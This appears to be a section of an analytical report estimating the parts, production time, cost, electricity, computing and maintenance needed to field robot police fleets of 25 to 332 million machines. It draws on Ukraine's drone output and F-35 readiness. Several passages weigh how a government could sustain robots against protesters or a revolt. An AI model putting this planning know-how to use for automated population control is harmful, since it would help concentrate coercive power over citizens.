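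A factory also needs parts, and the bottleneck part is the one whose supply runs out first as production rises. Epoch AI took the world's yearly output of each component and divided it by the number that one robot needs. The lowest result is the limit:

**most robots per year = lowest value of (world supply of a part ÷ number of that part per robot)**

The bottleneck in building humanoids is the precision reducer, a compact gearbox between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force, so the reducer trades speed for torque. With a 100-to-1 reducer, a motor that spins 3,000 times a minute with a torque of 1 newton-metre turns the joint 30 times a minute with almost 100 newton-metres. That is enough to hold up 10 kg at the end of a one-metre arm.

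Reducers have to be precise because a small error at the joint becomes a large one at the end of the limb. One degree of looseness at the hip lets a foot one metre away shift by 17 millimetres, and the knee and ankle add further errors. Laifual Drive (2026), a Chinese manufacturer, advertises a reducer accurate to less than a sixtieth of a degree, which would limit the shift from the hip to 0.3 millimetres.

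A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers. Epoch AI's reference design has six planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one. They go into joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs. The design also has four cycloidal reducers, in which a disc rolls around inside a ring. These are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids. Wrists and fingers use strain wave gears, which work by bending a flexible gear and fit into tighter spaces.

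The table shows the limit for each part and how much world supply would have to grow to cover replacements for the smallest and largest test fleets.

| Part | Humanoids a year from today's supply | Growth needed, smallest fleet | Growth needed, largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary or cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 10× | 133× |
| Strain wave gears | 1 million | 5× | 66× |
| Torque sensors, precise position sensors | 1.25 million | 4× | 53× |
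| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 3.3× | 44× |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 1.3× | 18× |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 1.1× | 15× |

Replacements for even the smallest fleet would take more than the world's current supply of each part in the table, so solving the reducer shortage alone would not be enough. Cameras are not a constraint. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras the world makes, so 66 million would use less than 7%.

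The limit of 500,000 applies only if robot makers get every reducer in the world, but makers of industrial arms and other machines want them too. The limit also depends on the robot's design. Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has roughly 50 actuators, the units that move a joint, in each hand. If other makers adopt hands that complex, the number of reducers per robot could triple, which would cut the limit to about 170,000. Epoch AI doubts that this will slow production much, because warehouse and light factory work doesn't need such hands. Police work might need them, though. Robots with simple grippers would be easier to build, but an enforcement fleet might need more of them, because its size depends mainly on how quickly its robots handle searches, arrests and disputes.

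The data on parts are poor as well. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls estimating the demand for robot components "nearly impossible", partly because there is no standard list of what goes into a robot. Epoch AI puts the world's output of strain wave gears at 12 million a year. Laifual Drive says it is the world's third-largest maker, yet it advertises having passed only one million units in total. Unless the two largest makers are much bigger, 12 million looks too high. If the true number were 3 million, strain wave gears would be the bottleneck and would limit production to about 250,000 humanoids a year.

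Repairs would draw on the same supply of gears as new robots. Laifual Drive says its gears last more than 10,000 hours. A robot on duty 60% of the time works about 26,000 hours in five years, so it could use up two or three sets of gears if its joints moved constantly. A robot that mostly stands and watches would need fewer.

All of these limits will rise as manufacturers respond to demand. Reducers require tolerances measured in micrometres, but unlike computer chips, they don't need clean rooms. The Shanghai company EYOU sold 95,000 complete robot joints in 2025 and expects to ship over a million in 2026, according to Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026). At 22 reducer-driven joints per robot, a million joints would be enough for 45,000 humanoids, which is most of what the two research firms expect the world to ship this year. The forecast is EYOU's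 own, and some of the joints may go into other kinds of robot, but it shows how much growth suppliers are planning for.

Epoch AI expects reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 in ordinary conditions, and thinks a surge in demand could multiply it by 10 to 30, enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year. The smallest test fleet falls within this range, but the middle one would need a 66-fold increase in reducer output.

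### How long each fleet would take to build

After combining the delays for factories and parts, Epoch AI concludes that 1.5–3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. It considers 5–10 million plausible, while anything above 15 million would take unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. These estimates are lower than the 10–30 million from the wartime comparison, but they are better to use because they account for specific obstacles.

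If output stays constant, the fleet cannot exceed yearly output times service life. If factories build 10 million robots a year and each lasts five years, the fleet stops growing at 50 million, because 10 million then wear out every year. The next table applies this rule to each type of robot at its end-of-2030 production rate, assuming every machine goes to enforcement. The rate for wheeled robots is less certain because it comes only from the wartime comparison.

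| Type | Output a year | Largest fleet | Time to 25 million | Time to 166 million | Time to 332 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 5–10 million | 25–50 million | 2.5–5 years | never | never |
| Quadrupeds | 8–15 million | 40–75 million | 1.7–3.1 years | never | never |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 0.5–1 billion | 1.5–3 months | 10–20 months | 20–40 months |
| Wheeled robots | 150–600 million | 0.75–3 billion | 2 weeks–2 months | 3–13 months | 7–27 months |

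The drones that accompany the ground robots would not limit production. A wheeled robot that could detain someone would be harder to make than a robot vacuum cleaner, because it would need arms, and the arms would need reducers. It would also struggle with stairs. Quadrupeds are easier to make than humanoids and can climb, but without arms they can only patrol, watch and block the way, so adding more of them doesn't help if nobody else can make arrests.

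Production would probably keep growing after 2030. Suppose humanoid output starts at 7.5 million a year, the middle of Epoch AI's plausible range, and doubles every year, about as fast as Soviet tank production grew in World War II. The smallest fleet would be complete around the end of September 2032, the middle one at the end of 2034 and the largest at the end of 2035. With quadrupeds, starting at 11.5 million a year, each fleet would be complete only about half a year sooner. If enforcement got a tenth of the robots instead of all of them, each fleet would take about three years longer.

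Building this fast would leave more factories than the fleet needs once it is complete. At that point, for the largest fleet, the world would be making about 240 million humanoids a year, more than three times the 66 million needed for replacements, so the extra factories would need other customers. A government could instead stop expanding production once output reaches the replacement rate, but the fleet would then take another five years to complete. The middle fleet would be ready in early 2038 and the largest in early 2039.

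All of these dates depend on a surge that has not happened, set off by robots that can do most manual work. If the surge comes ten years later than expected, all of the dates will be ten years later too.

### The comparison with cars

Replacements for the largest test fleet would come to 66 million robots a year. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, so this would be an industry of comparable size if robots were as hard to make as cars. *How quickly could robots scale up?*, an essay Benjamin Todd wrote in a personal capacity and 80,000 Hours republished, assumes that difficulty depends on weight. A year's output of cars weighs 135 billion kg, at 1,500 kg each, while a robot weighs about 80 kg. If converting the car factories wasted half of their capacity, they could reach roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps in less than five years. The replacements would then take about 8% of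 the car industry's capacity.

Epoch AI's figures for factory space give a very different answer. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year, and Epoch estimates 0.09 for humanoids, so building a robot takes slightly more space than building a car. Building replacements for the largest fleet would then take as much factory space as building 74 million cars a year, or 82% of the car industry's space.

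Weight is probably a worse guide than floor space, because the time needed to assemble a joint depends more on the number of parts and steps than on how heavy the parts are. But the floor-space figure is based on one new factory's target, and engineers may well learn to fit production lines into less space. Building the replacements would probably take between a tenth and most of the car industry's capacity, a range still too wide to be very useful.

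Neither comparison covers the parts. An executive at the Chinese carmaker Chery, which also builds robots, told the Global Times that about 70% of automotive capabilities could transfer to robotics, especially in the supply chain. He has an interest in saying so, but one of EYOU's suppliers, which forges parts for carmakers, already makes robot housings. Housings are relatively easy to make, though, and the limits on reducers and sensors would remain until suppliers built new production lines for them.

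### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine shows how quickly a country can increase production of a simpler machine when its survival depends on it. An analyst at the Ukrainian research group Snake Island recalls in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* (2026) that the country had about 3,000 drones in February 2022, nearly all imported fully assembled from China. In July 2026 President Zelensky claimed that Ukraine was making 10 million a year and aimed to reach 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year*, 2026).

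Independent estimates are lower. Military analysts put Ukraine's output at roughly 4 million in 2025 and expect 5–6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* (2026). In the NV interview *Это безумная цифра* ("It's a crazy number"), DroneUA co-founder Valeriy Yakovenko gives 4.7–5.2 million for 2025 and thinks 15 million is possible in 2026. Ukrainian intelligence estimates Russia's output at 1.2–1.8 million a year, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* (2026).

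Part of the gap comes from what people count. Most of Ukraine's drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video, usually into a target. A Ukrainian serviceman's forecast of 8–9 million for 2026, reported in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), covers only FPV drones, not bombers or interceptors. Other figures describe factories' capacity rather than their output. Yakovenko says government money usually pays for only about a third of manufacturers' capacity, and donations are one source of funding for the rest.

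Purchases are a third thing to count. The rise reported in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) is in deliveries to the defence ministry's procurement agency, which were almost 3.7 times as high as in the same period of 2025. These deliveries can rise much faster than production if the ministry is now buying drones that volunteers used to pay for.

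The independent estimates imply growth of 25–50% in 2026, or a doubling every 20 to 37 months, which is close to the worldwide trend for drones. The thousandfold growth came earlier and started from almost nothing. Humanoid production could slow in the same way once it reaches the millions.

Ukraine expanded drone production so fast partly because it could buy the parts. It now assembles about 99% of its drones itself, but according to Militarnyi its own factories make 85% of the frames and at most 25% of the motors, thermal cameras and flight electronics. Direct deliveries from China fell from almost 90% of imported components in early 2024 to 28% in the first eight months of 2026, according to customs data reported in UA.News' *China’s share of direct drone parts supplies falls to 28%* (2026). Some parts now arriving from Poland and the Czech Republic were probably also made in China. One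 manufacturer thinks replacing all Chinese parts with Western ones could raise costs by up to 60% and reduce output by a similar proportion.

Domestic production of drone parts takes longer to set up than drone assembly. Motor-G, Ukraine's largest maker of drone motors, needed seven months to build a prototype and a year and a half to reach mass production, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Little by little away from China*. It was then making nearly 100,000 motors a month and still importing the magnets. At four motors per drone, that is enough for about 300,000 drones a year, less than a tenth of the lower estimate for 2025.

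Motor-G is a better guide to building ground robots than Ukraine's drone assemblers are. A small drone's motors usually turn the propellers directly, without a precision reducer, and an FPV drone typically needs to work only once. A government that wanted millions of humanoids would have to expand the supply of several hard-to-make parts at once, and no foreign supplier would be big enough to cover the shortage in the meantime.

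### What the bodies would cost

The prices here cover the robot's body and leave out any data centres that help to control it.

| Test fleet | Purchase at $30,000 each | Purchase at $300,000 each | Yearly replacements at $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | $0.75 trillion | $7.5 trillion | $0.15 trillion |
| 166 million | $5 trillion | $50 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 332 million | $10 trillion | $100 trillion | $2 trillion |

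The lower price is close to the current average. Smart Analytics Global expects the industry to earn about $1.6 billion from almost 60,000 humanoids in 2026, or $27,000 each. But that average includes many robots for research, education and consumers, which may be too light or too fragile for police work.

Industrial models cost more. The Chinese company UBTech earned about 821 million yuan from full-size humanoids in 2025, according to the news digest The Robot Beat (2026), and CGTN (2026) reports shipments of 1,000. That comes to roughly $120,000 per robot, although the revenue may include software and services. Todd gives a similar figure of $100,000 for a humanoid in 2025.

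A government that refuses to depend on China would pay even more. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that the same robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. If that ratio applied to UBTech's robots, each would cost around $260,000, so the higher price in the table is not absurd.

Drones show a similar premium for military equipment. *Drones*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI (Tollast, 2025), compares two quadcopters from 2022 with thermal cameras of the same resolution. The Chinese one cost about $5,000, while the American one, built to military standards with strong encryption, cost $14,800. The small drones would add about a sixth to the price of the test fleets' $30,000 robots at $5,000 each, and about half at $14,800.

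Mass production should push prices down. Todd assumes that costs fall 20% each time output doubles, a rate taken from solar energy, but notes that estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. Raising output from 60,000 robots a year to the 5 million needed for the smallest fleet would take a little over six doublings. A $27,000 robot would then cost about $6,500 at Todd's rate, or $19,000 at 5%. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would be priced below $20,000 by the end of the decade (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*).

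In the short run, however, a government that rushed its orders could drive up the price of parts. Actuators make up 40–60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, and they contain the reducers that would be in short supply. If the rush doubled the price of actuators, the parts for each robot would cost 40–60% more until new suppliers caught up. A government that spread its orders over ten years would avoid much of this increase but would have to keep its human police until the robots arrived.

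## Powering the machines and their computers

A robot police force needs energy to build the robots, move them and run the computers behind their AI. An estimate should treat these three demands separately because they depend on different things. Manufacturing energy depends on how many robots the factories have to make each year. Power for movement depends mainly on the robots' weight, and anyone can check it with a meter. Power for computing depends on how much calculation police work takes, which could be a hundred times more or less than the central estimate.

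The world used 31,779 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to figures from the think tank Ember in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours.

### Keeping a drone in the air

A drone hovers by pushing air downwards hard enough to balance its weight. Pushing a lot of air slowly takes less power than pushing a little air fast, so large rotors are more economical than small ones. For a drone of mass m whose rotors sweep a total area A, with g for gravity (9.81 m/s²) and ρ for the density of air (1.225 kg/m³ at sea level):

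**hover power = √((mg)³ ÷ (2ρA)) ÷ efficiency**

A 1 kg quadcopter has four rotors, each 25 cm across, that together sweep 0.196 square metres. The theoretical minimum power it needs to hover is 44 watts. If the propellers and motors waste half of the energy, the drone draws about 89 watts.

Half is a reasonable assumption for efficiency. *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters* (Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2021) uses 60% for the propellers and 75% for the motors, or 45% overall, which would raise the power figure to 98 watts. *Energy use and life cycle greenhouse gas emissions of drones* (Stolaroff, Samaras and colleagues, 2018) compares a similar model with measurements from 1,073 flight segments. An efficiency of about 50% fitted the data at low speed and about 70% at higher speeds, where forward motion gives the rotors extra lift. A drone that keeps moving can therefore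 use less power than one that hovers over a crowd.

Making a drone's battery bigger adds less and less hovering time, because the drone has to lift the extra weight. The batteries in the tests by Stolaroff and colleagues held 150 watt-hours per kilogram. With such batteries, a 1 kg drone that uses 80% of its charge before landing needs 370 grams of battery, more than a third of its weight, to hover for half an hour. Doubling the battery adds only seven or eight minutes. Hovering time peaks at about 39 minutes, when the battery weighs twice as much as everything else, and this estimate does not include the stronger motors the drone would need. Increasing the energy stored per kilogram would help more. With 370 grams of battery at 250 watt-hours per kilogram, the original 1 kg drone could hover for 50 minutes.

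Watching one place continuously therefore takes several drones in rotation:

**drones per continuous patrol = (flight time + charging time) ÷ (flight time − travel time)**

Suppose a drone flies for 30 minutes, spends 10 of them getting there and back, and then charges for an hour. It watches for 20 minutes in every 90, so each continuous patrol needs 4.5 drones, three of which are charging at any moment. Swapping batteries in a couple of minutes could cut this to two drones per patrol, but the spare batteries would still need three chargers.

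The test fleets have one drone for every ground robot. The middle fleet would have 166 million drones and could keep about 37 million in position at once. Each drone would be in the air a third of the time and would draw an average of 33 watts from the grid if charging wastes a tenth of the energy. The drones in the three fleets would use 7, 48 and 95 TWh a year, much less than the ground robots.

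### Standing and walking

A wheeled robot can use almost no power when parked, but a legged robot usually has to hold itself up, and its electronics stay on while it does so. *Cellular-enabled Collaborative Robots Planning and Operations for Search-and-Rescue Scenarios* (2024) reports that a Unitree Go1, a small quadruped, draws about 80 watts when standing idle, compared with 0.3 watts for a wheeled robot. This comparison overstates the advantage of wheels because the quadruped also carries more hardware, but the difference matters for a force that would spend much of its time standing guard.

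Posture also affects how much power a robot uses. A larger quadruped in *Traversing Steep and Granular Martian Analog Slopes With a Dynamic Quadrupedal Robot* (2021) used 100 watts with its motors off, 220 watts standing with its legs extended and 325 watts crouching. A robot on guard could save more than half of its power by lying down with its motors off, though it would take longer to respond and look less imposing.

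The best power figures for humanoids come from small machines. In *Stay Seated*, Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii (2026) taught a Unitree G1 to move around on an office chair. The robot drew 111 watts standing and 101 watts seated. At the standing rate, its 421 watt-hour battery would last about 3.8 hours, though that is extrapolated from one-minute trials.

Movement adds to the power demand. *X2-N* (2026) describes a 30.7 kg research humanoid that can switch between feet and wheels. It drew 128–173 watts when walking at up to 1 metre per second and 94–111 watts when rolling at the same speeds. At the top speed, walking a kilometre took 48 watt-hours. A delivery quadcopter carrying a half-kilogram package can cover a kilometre on about 22 watt-hours, according to a model built from 188 test flights (Rodrigues, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022, *Drone flight data reveal energy and greenhouse gas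 emissions savings*). Drones therefore need relatively little energy to cover distance, but they use a lot when watching one spot unless they can land on a roof.

Measurements of full-size humanoids are hard to find, but their power use can be estimated in two ways. If power rises in proportion to weight, an 80 kg version of the research humanoid would draw about 330–450 watts when walking. The other estimate uses the size of the power supply. *ToddlerBot* (2025), which presents a miniature humanoid, reports that full-scale models often need supplies of more than 2 kW. Supplies have to cover brief peaks, so the average draw is lower. ToddlerBot's own supply provides up to 300 watts, five times the 60 watts that its motors use on average when walking. At the same ratio, a humanoid with a 2 kW supply would average 400 watts when walking.

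Heavier work would take more power. In a laboratory test reported in *Scientific Exploration of Challenging Planetary Analog Environments* (2023), a legged robot with an arm used 403–475 watts to walk, on top of its standby power, while the arm stayed still. Nobody seems to have published how much power a robot uses while restraining a person.

A robot drawing 400 watts would need a 1.6 kWh battery to work for four hours. The battery would weigh 11 kg at 150 watt-hours per kilogram. To reach the 60% availability assumed for the test fleets, the robot could be off duty for no more than 2 hours 40 minutes after each four-hour shift. If repairs took up 10% of its time, two hours would remain for charging. At twice the power, it would empty the battery in two hours and have to recharge it in one, and fast charging wears batteries out sooner. Swapping batteries would avoid the wait but require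 spares.

A robot that draws 400 watts for 60% of the time, with a tenth of the electricity lost in charging, takes an average of about 270 watts from the grid. Allowing 1 kW per robot around the clock would leave room for heavier bodies and harder work.

| Test fleet | At 270 watts | At 1 kW | Share of world electricity at 1 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 58 TWh | 220 TWh | 0.7% |
| 166 million | 390 TWh | 1,450 TWh | 4.6% |
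| 332 million | 780 TWh | 2,900 TWh | 9.2% |

The lower column is probably more accurate for robots that mostly stand and walk. The higher column is safer for planning, because a power station takes longer to build than a robot.

### How much computing a robot needs

A robot that can search a house or calm an argument needs a great deal of computing. No such robot exists to measure, so estimates usually use the human brain as a substitute. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Another takes the computing used by software that roughly imitates one part of the brain, such as the part that handles vision, and scales that figure up to the whole brain.

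He concluded that 1 PFLOP/s, a million billion arithmetic operations per second, would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He found anything from a hundredth of that to a hundred times as much plausible, but warned that the numbers come from back-of-the-envelope calculations.

A current server with eight AI processors delivers roughly 30 PFLOP/s in low-precision arithmetic, so it could run 30 robots. It draws about 12 kW and costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and network. That is about 400 watts and $14,000 per robot.

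The sums for the middle fleet are as follows.

| Computing per robot | Servers | Electricity a year | Cost with buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 PFLOP/s | 55,000 | 6 TWh | $24 billion |
| 1 PFLOP/s | 5.5 million | 580 TWh | $2.4 trillion |
| 100 PFLOP/s | 550 million | 58,000 TWh | $235 trillion |

Computing uses a negligible amount of electricity in the first row and almost twice what the world uses in the last, where the fleet is impossible with today's hardware. No other item in the estimate varies this much. At the central figure, the smallest fleet needs 88 TWh of electricity and $0.35 trillion of servers, and the largest needs 1,160 TWh and $4.7 trillion.

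For comparison, the world's data centres used 788 TWh in 2025, according to Energy Institute figures in Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. Another estimate is 485 TWh. The middle fleet would therefore need between 75% and 120% as much electricity as data centres already use. Those two estimates differ by about 300 TWh, and a forecast for robots that don't exist yet deserves even less confidence.

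The figure may be lower than 1 PFLOP/s, because the brain does many things that police work doesn't require and, as Carlsmith points out, the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. Zhang (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* that Hangxing No.2, a traffic robot that joined a patrol team at the event, carries a computer capable of 275 trillion operations per second. That is about a quarter of the central figure, although chip makers usually quote such ratings for simpler arithmetic. This computer is enough for the easier part of the job, such as patrolling preset routes, making traffic gestures and warning pedestrians who step into the road.

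Robots could also share servers. If only 60% of the robots are on duty at once, the middle fleet could run on 3.3 million servers and 350 TWh a year. But a government that built only that many servers could not run extra robots in an emergency, even if it had postponed their repairs to get them onto the streets.

The figure may be higher, mainly because processors rarely reach their rated speed. They often wait for data from memory, whereas Carlsmith's estimate assumes that memory and communication are not constraints. If the servers ran at a third of their rated speed, the fleet would need three times as many.

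Training an AI system takes far more computing than using it once, but the whole fleet can share the trained system. Carlsmith mentions an image-recognition system that took about a billion times as much computing to train as to classify a single picture. If 166 million robots each used it to classify ten pictures a second, within 0.6 seconds they would have used as much computing as the training did. Larger systems would take longer to reach that point, but for a fleet this size, running the AI is likely to take more computing than training it.

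More computing per robot could save money. At $30,000 per body and $14,000 of servers per robot, the middle fleet costs about $7.3 trillion. If twice the computing made robots twice as fast at handling searches, arrests and disputes, the fleet could shrink by almost half and the bill would fall to about $5 trillion. It is unknown whether extra computing would speed robots up that much, since a robot may be slow at handcuffing someone because of its hands rather than its computing.

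### On board or in a data centre

If the G1 carried a 400-watt computer, its battery would last about 50 minutes standing still instead of 3.8 hours. Keeping the servers in a data centre avoids this, but the robot then needs a radio link. Receiving data over a mobile network took 16 watts on the quadruped in *Cellular-enabled Collaborative Robots Planning and Operations for Search-and-Rescue Scenarios*, far less than the 400 watts needed for onboard computing.

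The link to the data centre is a weakness, though. A robot has to adjust its balance many times a second and cannot wait for a distant server, so at least that part of the control must stay on board. A sensible design would also let the robot walk home or hold its position when the signal fails. Adding more abilities on board shortens battery life, but any that depend on the data centre stop working when the robot loses its signal in a tunnel or basement.

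### Energy to make the machines

Life-cycle studies add up the energy that goes into a product, from mining the materials to scrapping the remains. Stolaroff and colleagues' study comparing delivery drones with lorries includes battery manufacturing. There seems to be no equivalent study for humanoid robots, so this report can only give a rough range.

For a low estimate of the energy needed to make one robot, suppose it were 80 kg of solid aluminium, one of the more energy-intensive common metals. Smelting takes about 15 kWh per kilogram, or 1,200 kWh for the robot. This leaves out machining, electronics and the battery.

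Estimating from the robot's price gives a higher figure. The world economy uses about 0.28 kWh of electricity per dollar of output, assuming world output of roughly $115 trillion. If making robots uses electricity at the same rate, a $30,000 robot takes about 8,300 kWh to make, nearly as much as it would use in a year at 1 kW. This method would be misleading for a $300,000 robot. It would give a figure ten times as high, even though much of the higher price would pay for engineers and small production runs.

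If the robots last five years and none are lost to attacks, building replacements for the middle fleet would take 40 to 275 TWh of electricity a year. Building the fleet initially would take up to 1,400 TWh, spread over the construction period. Both methods count only electricity, not the coal and gas that mines, steelworks and chemical plants burn directly, so total energy use would be higher.

The next table adds up the three demands, using the generous figure for robots' movement, the central one for computing and the higher one for manufacturing.

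| TWh a year | 25 million | 166 million | 332 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the ground robots | 220 | 1,450 | 2,900 |
| Flying the drones | 7 | 48 | 95 |
| Computing | 88 | 580 | 1,160 |
| Making replacement robots | 41 | 275 | 550 |
| Total | 360 | 2,350 | 4,700 |
| Share of world electricity in 2025 | 1.1% | 7.4% | 15% |

The middle fleet's total falls to about 830 TWh, or 2.6% of world electricity, assuming 270 watts per robot, shared servers and the low figure for manufacturing.

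World electricity supply is growing fast enough to meet either total. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that demand rose by 849 TWh in 2025, and the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports a similar rise in generation. At that rate, less than three years of growth would cover even the middle fleet's higher total, and the fleet would take longer than that to build. However, other customers also want the new electricity, and the largest fleet would use five and a half years of growth.

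At an assumed 10 cents per kWh, electricity for the middle fleet and its servers would cost about $210 billion a year, about a fifth of the $1 trillion needed each year for replacement robots at $30,000 each. The electricity figure excludes manufacturing energy, which is already included in the robots' price.

### Peaks, weak grids and blackouts

A yearly total doesn't show whether electricity is available where and when the robots need it. The world uses an average of about 440 watts of electricity per person, including industry. Forty robots per 1,000 people, each using 1 kW to move, would add 40 watts per person. That would almost double demand in a country that uses a tenth of the world average. The government could put the servers abroad if it trusted the host country, but the robots have to charge where they work.

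Many robots can also need charging at the same time. Suppose a city of one million has 40,000 robots, and all return from a long confrontation with empty 1.6 kWh batteries. Recharging them within an hour would take about 70 megawatts. A city with average consumption uses 440 megawatts, so its power stations could probably supply this, although the cables to individual charging depots might not be able to carry it. A city with a tenth of that consumption could not recharge them that quickly. Staggering the charging would solve the problem on a normal day but keep robots off the streets in a crisis.

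Protesters might be able to exploit the robots' limited battery life without attacking anything. If the robots can stand for four hours on a charge and a crowd stays for two days, the government needs enough machines to keep replacing the ones that leave to charge. If it sends every robot at once, it could have too few charged replacements a few hours later.

A robot that patrols all night on a four-hour battery also has to charge at night. Solar power, which met three quarters of the growth in electricity demand in 2025 according to Ember, is most plentiful around midday. Spare batteries or storage at the depot could carry solar power into the evening, at extra cost.

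Remote areas need many small charging stations. Stolaroff and colleagues estimate that delivery drones with a range of 3.5 km would need about four bases to cover San Francisco and up to 112 for the populated parts of the wider Bay Area. A patrol drone that flies at 10 metres per second for five minutes each way can watch places up to 3 km from its base, an area of 28 square kilometres. Where 50 people live in each square kilometre, the smallest fleet would have about four robots and four drones per base, not quite enough drones to keep one in position all the time.

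Where there is no grid, that base would have to generate its own power. Four robots at 1 kW each use almost 100 kWh a day. If solar panels average a sixth of their rated output, the base would need about 24 kW of panels and roughly 50 kWh of storage to last a 12-hour night, with more for cloudy days. If each robot used 270 watts, about a quarter of this would be enough. Diesel generators would be simpler to install but would need fuel deliveries.

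Backup power for the whole fleet would be a much larger project. To keep the middle fleet and its servers running through a one-day worldwide blackout, the government would need about 5,600 GWh of storage. Ember estimates that the world deployed 250 GWh of batteries in 2025, so deploying this much would take 22 years at that rate. Even the smallest fleet would need more than three years' worth. Deployment would probably take less time than this, since it grew by 46% in 2025 and battery costs fell by 45%. Blackouts rarely hit everywhere at once, but each region would still need its own reserve because opponents may try to cut the power.

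The robots' own batteries would provide some of that reserve. If each held 1.6 kWh, the middle fleet would carry about 270 GWh, slightly more than the storage the world deployed in 2025. That would keep the robots moving for up to four hours, but the servers would need separate backup power. If a data centre lost power, every robot that depends on it would be disabled within moments, even with a full battery. The first backup generators should therefore go to the data centres, which need 66 GW for the middle fleet, because the charging depots can go without power for a few hours.

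## Keeping the machines working

The test fleets are assumed to be available 60% of the time, charging 30% of the time and under repair the other 10%. Battery size and charging speed determine the charging time, but the repair time is a guess. If breakdowns cut availability to 30%, the middle fleet would need 332 million robots instead of 166 million to do the same work.

### Why a four-hour repair can take a week

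Availability is easiest to calculate over one cycle, from one time a robot leaves the workshop to the next. The robot works, stopping to charge, until it breaks down, and then someone has to get the right part and fit it. The average time on duty before a breakdown is the mean time between failures.

**availability = uptime ÷ (uptime + downtime)**

Uptime is the hours on duty. Downtime is the sum of charging, hands-on repair and waiting for parts.

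Suppose a robot works for an average of 200 hours between failures and charges for two hours after every four on duty, which adds 100 hours of charging. A technician needs four hours to repair it. If the part is on the shelf, the robot is on duty 200 ÷ (200 + 100 + 4), or 66%, of the time. The 200 hours and the four hours are assumptions, but the effect of adding a wait for the part is similar for other plausible values.

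| Average wait for a part | Availability | Robots needed to do the middle fleet's work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 151 million |
| 1 day | 61% | 163 million |
| 1 week | 42% | 235 million |
| 1 month | 20% | 510 million |

With a one-week wait, doubling the technician's speed would raise availability by only 0.2 percentage points, while halving the wait would raise it by nine. Doubling the time between failures would help about as much, but it would require redesigning the robot, whereas a government can shorten the wait by buying more spares.

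Most repairs don't have to wait for parts. If a depot stocks the parts for six out of seven breakdowns, and the part for the seventh takes a week to arrive, the average wait is one day. The 60% assumed for the test fleets is therefore reasonable if depots can fix about six in seven breakdowns with parts they have in stock.

The example robot is on duty for about 5,250 hours a year and breaks down 26 times in that period, so a depot with 100 robots has about seven breakdowns a day. If each repair uses one part and a replacement takes a week to arrive, the depot has about 50 parts on order at any moment.

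If every breakdown involves the same part, the depot needs about 65 spares, including those on order, to fix 98% of breakdowns without waiting for a part. If the failures are spread evenly over 50 different parts, it needs about four of each, or 200 in total, because a spare knee cannot replace an elbow. A fleet with many models of robot therefore needs far more spares than a standardised fleet of the same size.

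### A fighter fleet that outgrew its spare parts

The F-35 fighter shows what can happen when a government buys machines faster than it builds up their support. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), by the US Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reports how often the jets were "mission capable", meaning able to fly and carry out at least one of their tasks. That rate fell from 67% in the 2021 fiscal year to 44% in 2025. The share of time they could perform all of their tasks fell from 38% to 25%.

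Over the same period, the US fleet grew from about 450 jets to more than 800. Multiplying fleet size by the rate gives roughly 300 usable jets in 2021 and 350 in 2025, so a fleet almost 80% larger provided only about a sixth more usable jets.

The office that runs the programme named slow depot repairs and difficulty getting parts as root causes. It had long underestimated how many spares the fleet would need, and maintenance crews often waited until a part ran out before ordering more. Manufacturers could not make enough of some parts, such as the canopy over the cockpit. Several versions of the jet are in service, each with its own parts and procedures. Software delays also contributed to the decline. In 2025, according to Air Force officials, these delays left some new jets unfit for missions when they arrived.

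The programme office wants an extra $13.7 billion by 2031 to raise the rate to 80%, about half of it for spare parts and repair materials. GAO warns that suppliers still cannot make enough of some key parts, so the money alone may not raise the rate that far.

A humanoid robot is much simpler than a supersonic jet, so the F-35's failure rate and costs don't apply to it. An older GAO audit covered 1,355 Air Force and Navy aircraft that cost $13.6 billion a year to maintain, or about $10 million each, over 300 times the price of a $30,000 robot. But the F-35 programme office also concluded that it and the armed services had put buying aircraft ahead of building repair capacity. A government in a hurry to replace its police would be tempted to make the same mistake, because reducers are scarce and every one kept as a spare is one fewer for new robots.

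Operators can also concentrate spares where they matter most. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* says the F-35s sent into combat performed very well because they had enough parts and experienced maintenance crews. The magazine adds that this strained the rest of the fleet. A government could likewise keep the robots in its capital working during a revolt by taking parts from the provinces, as long as the provinces stayed quiet.

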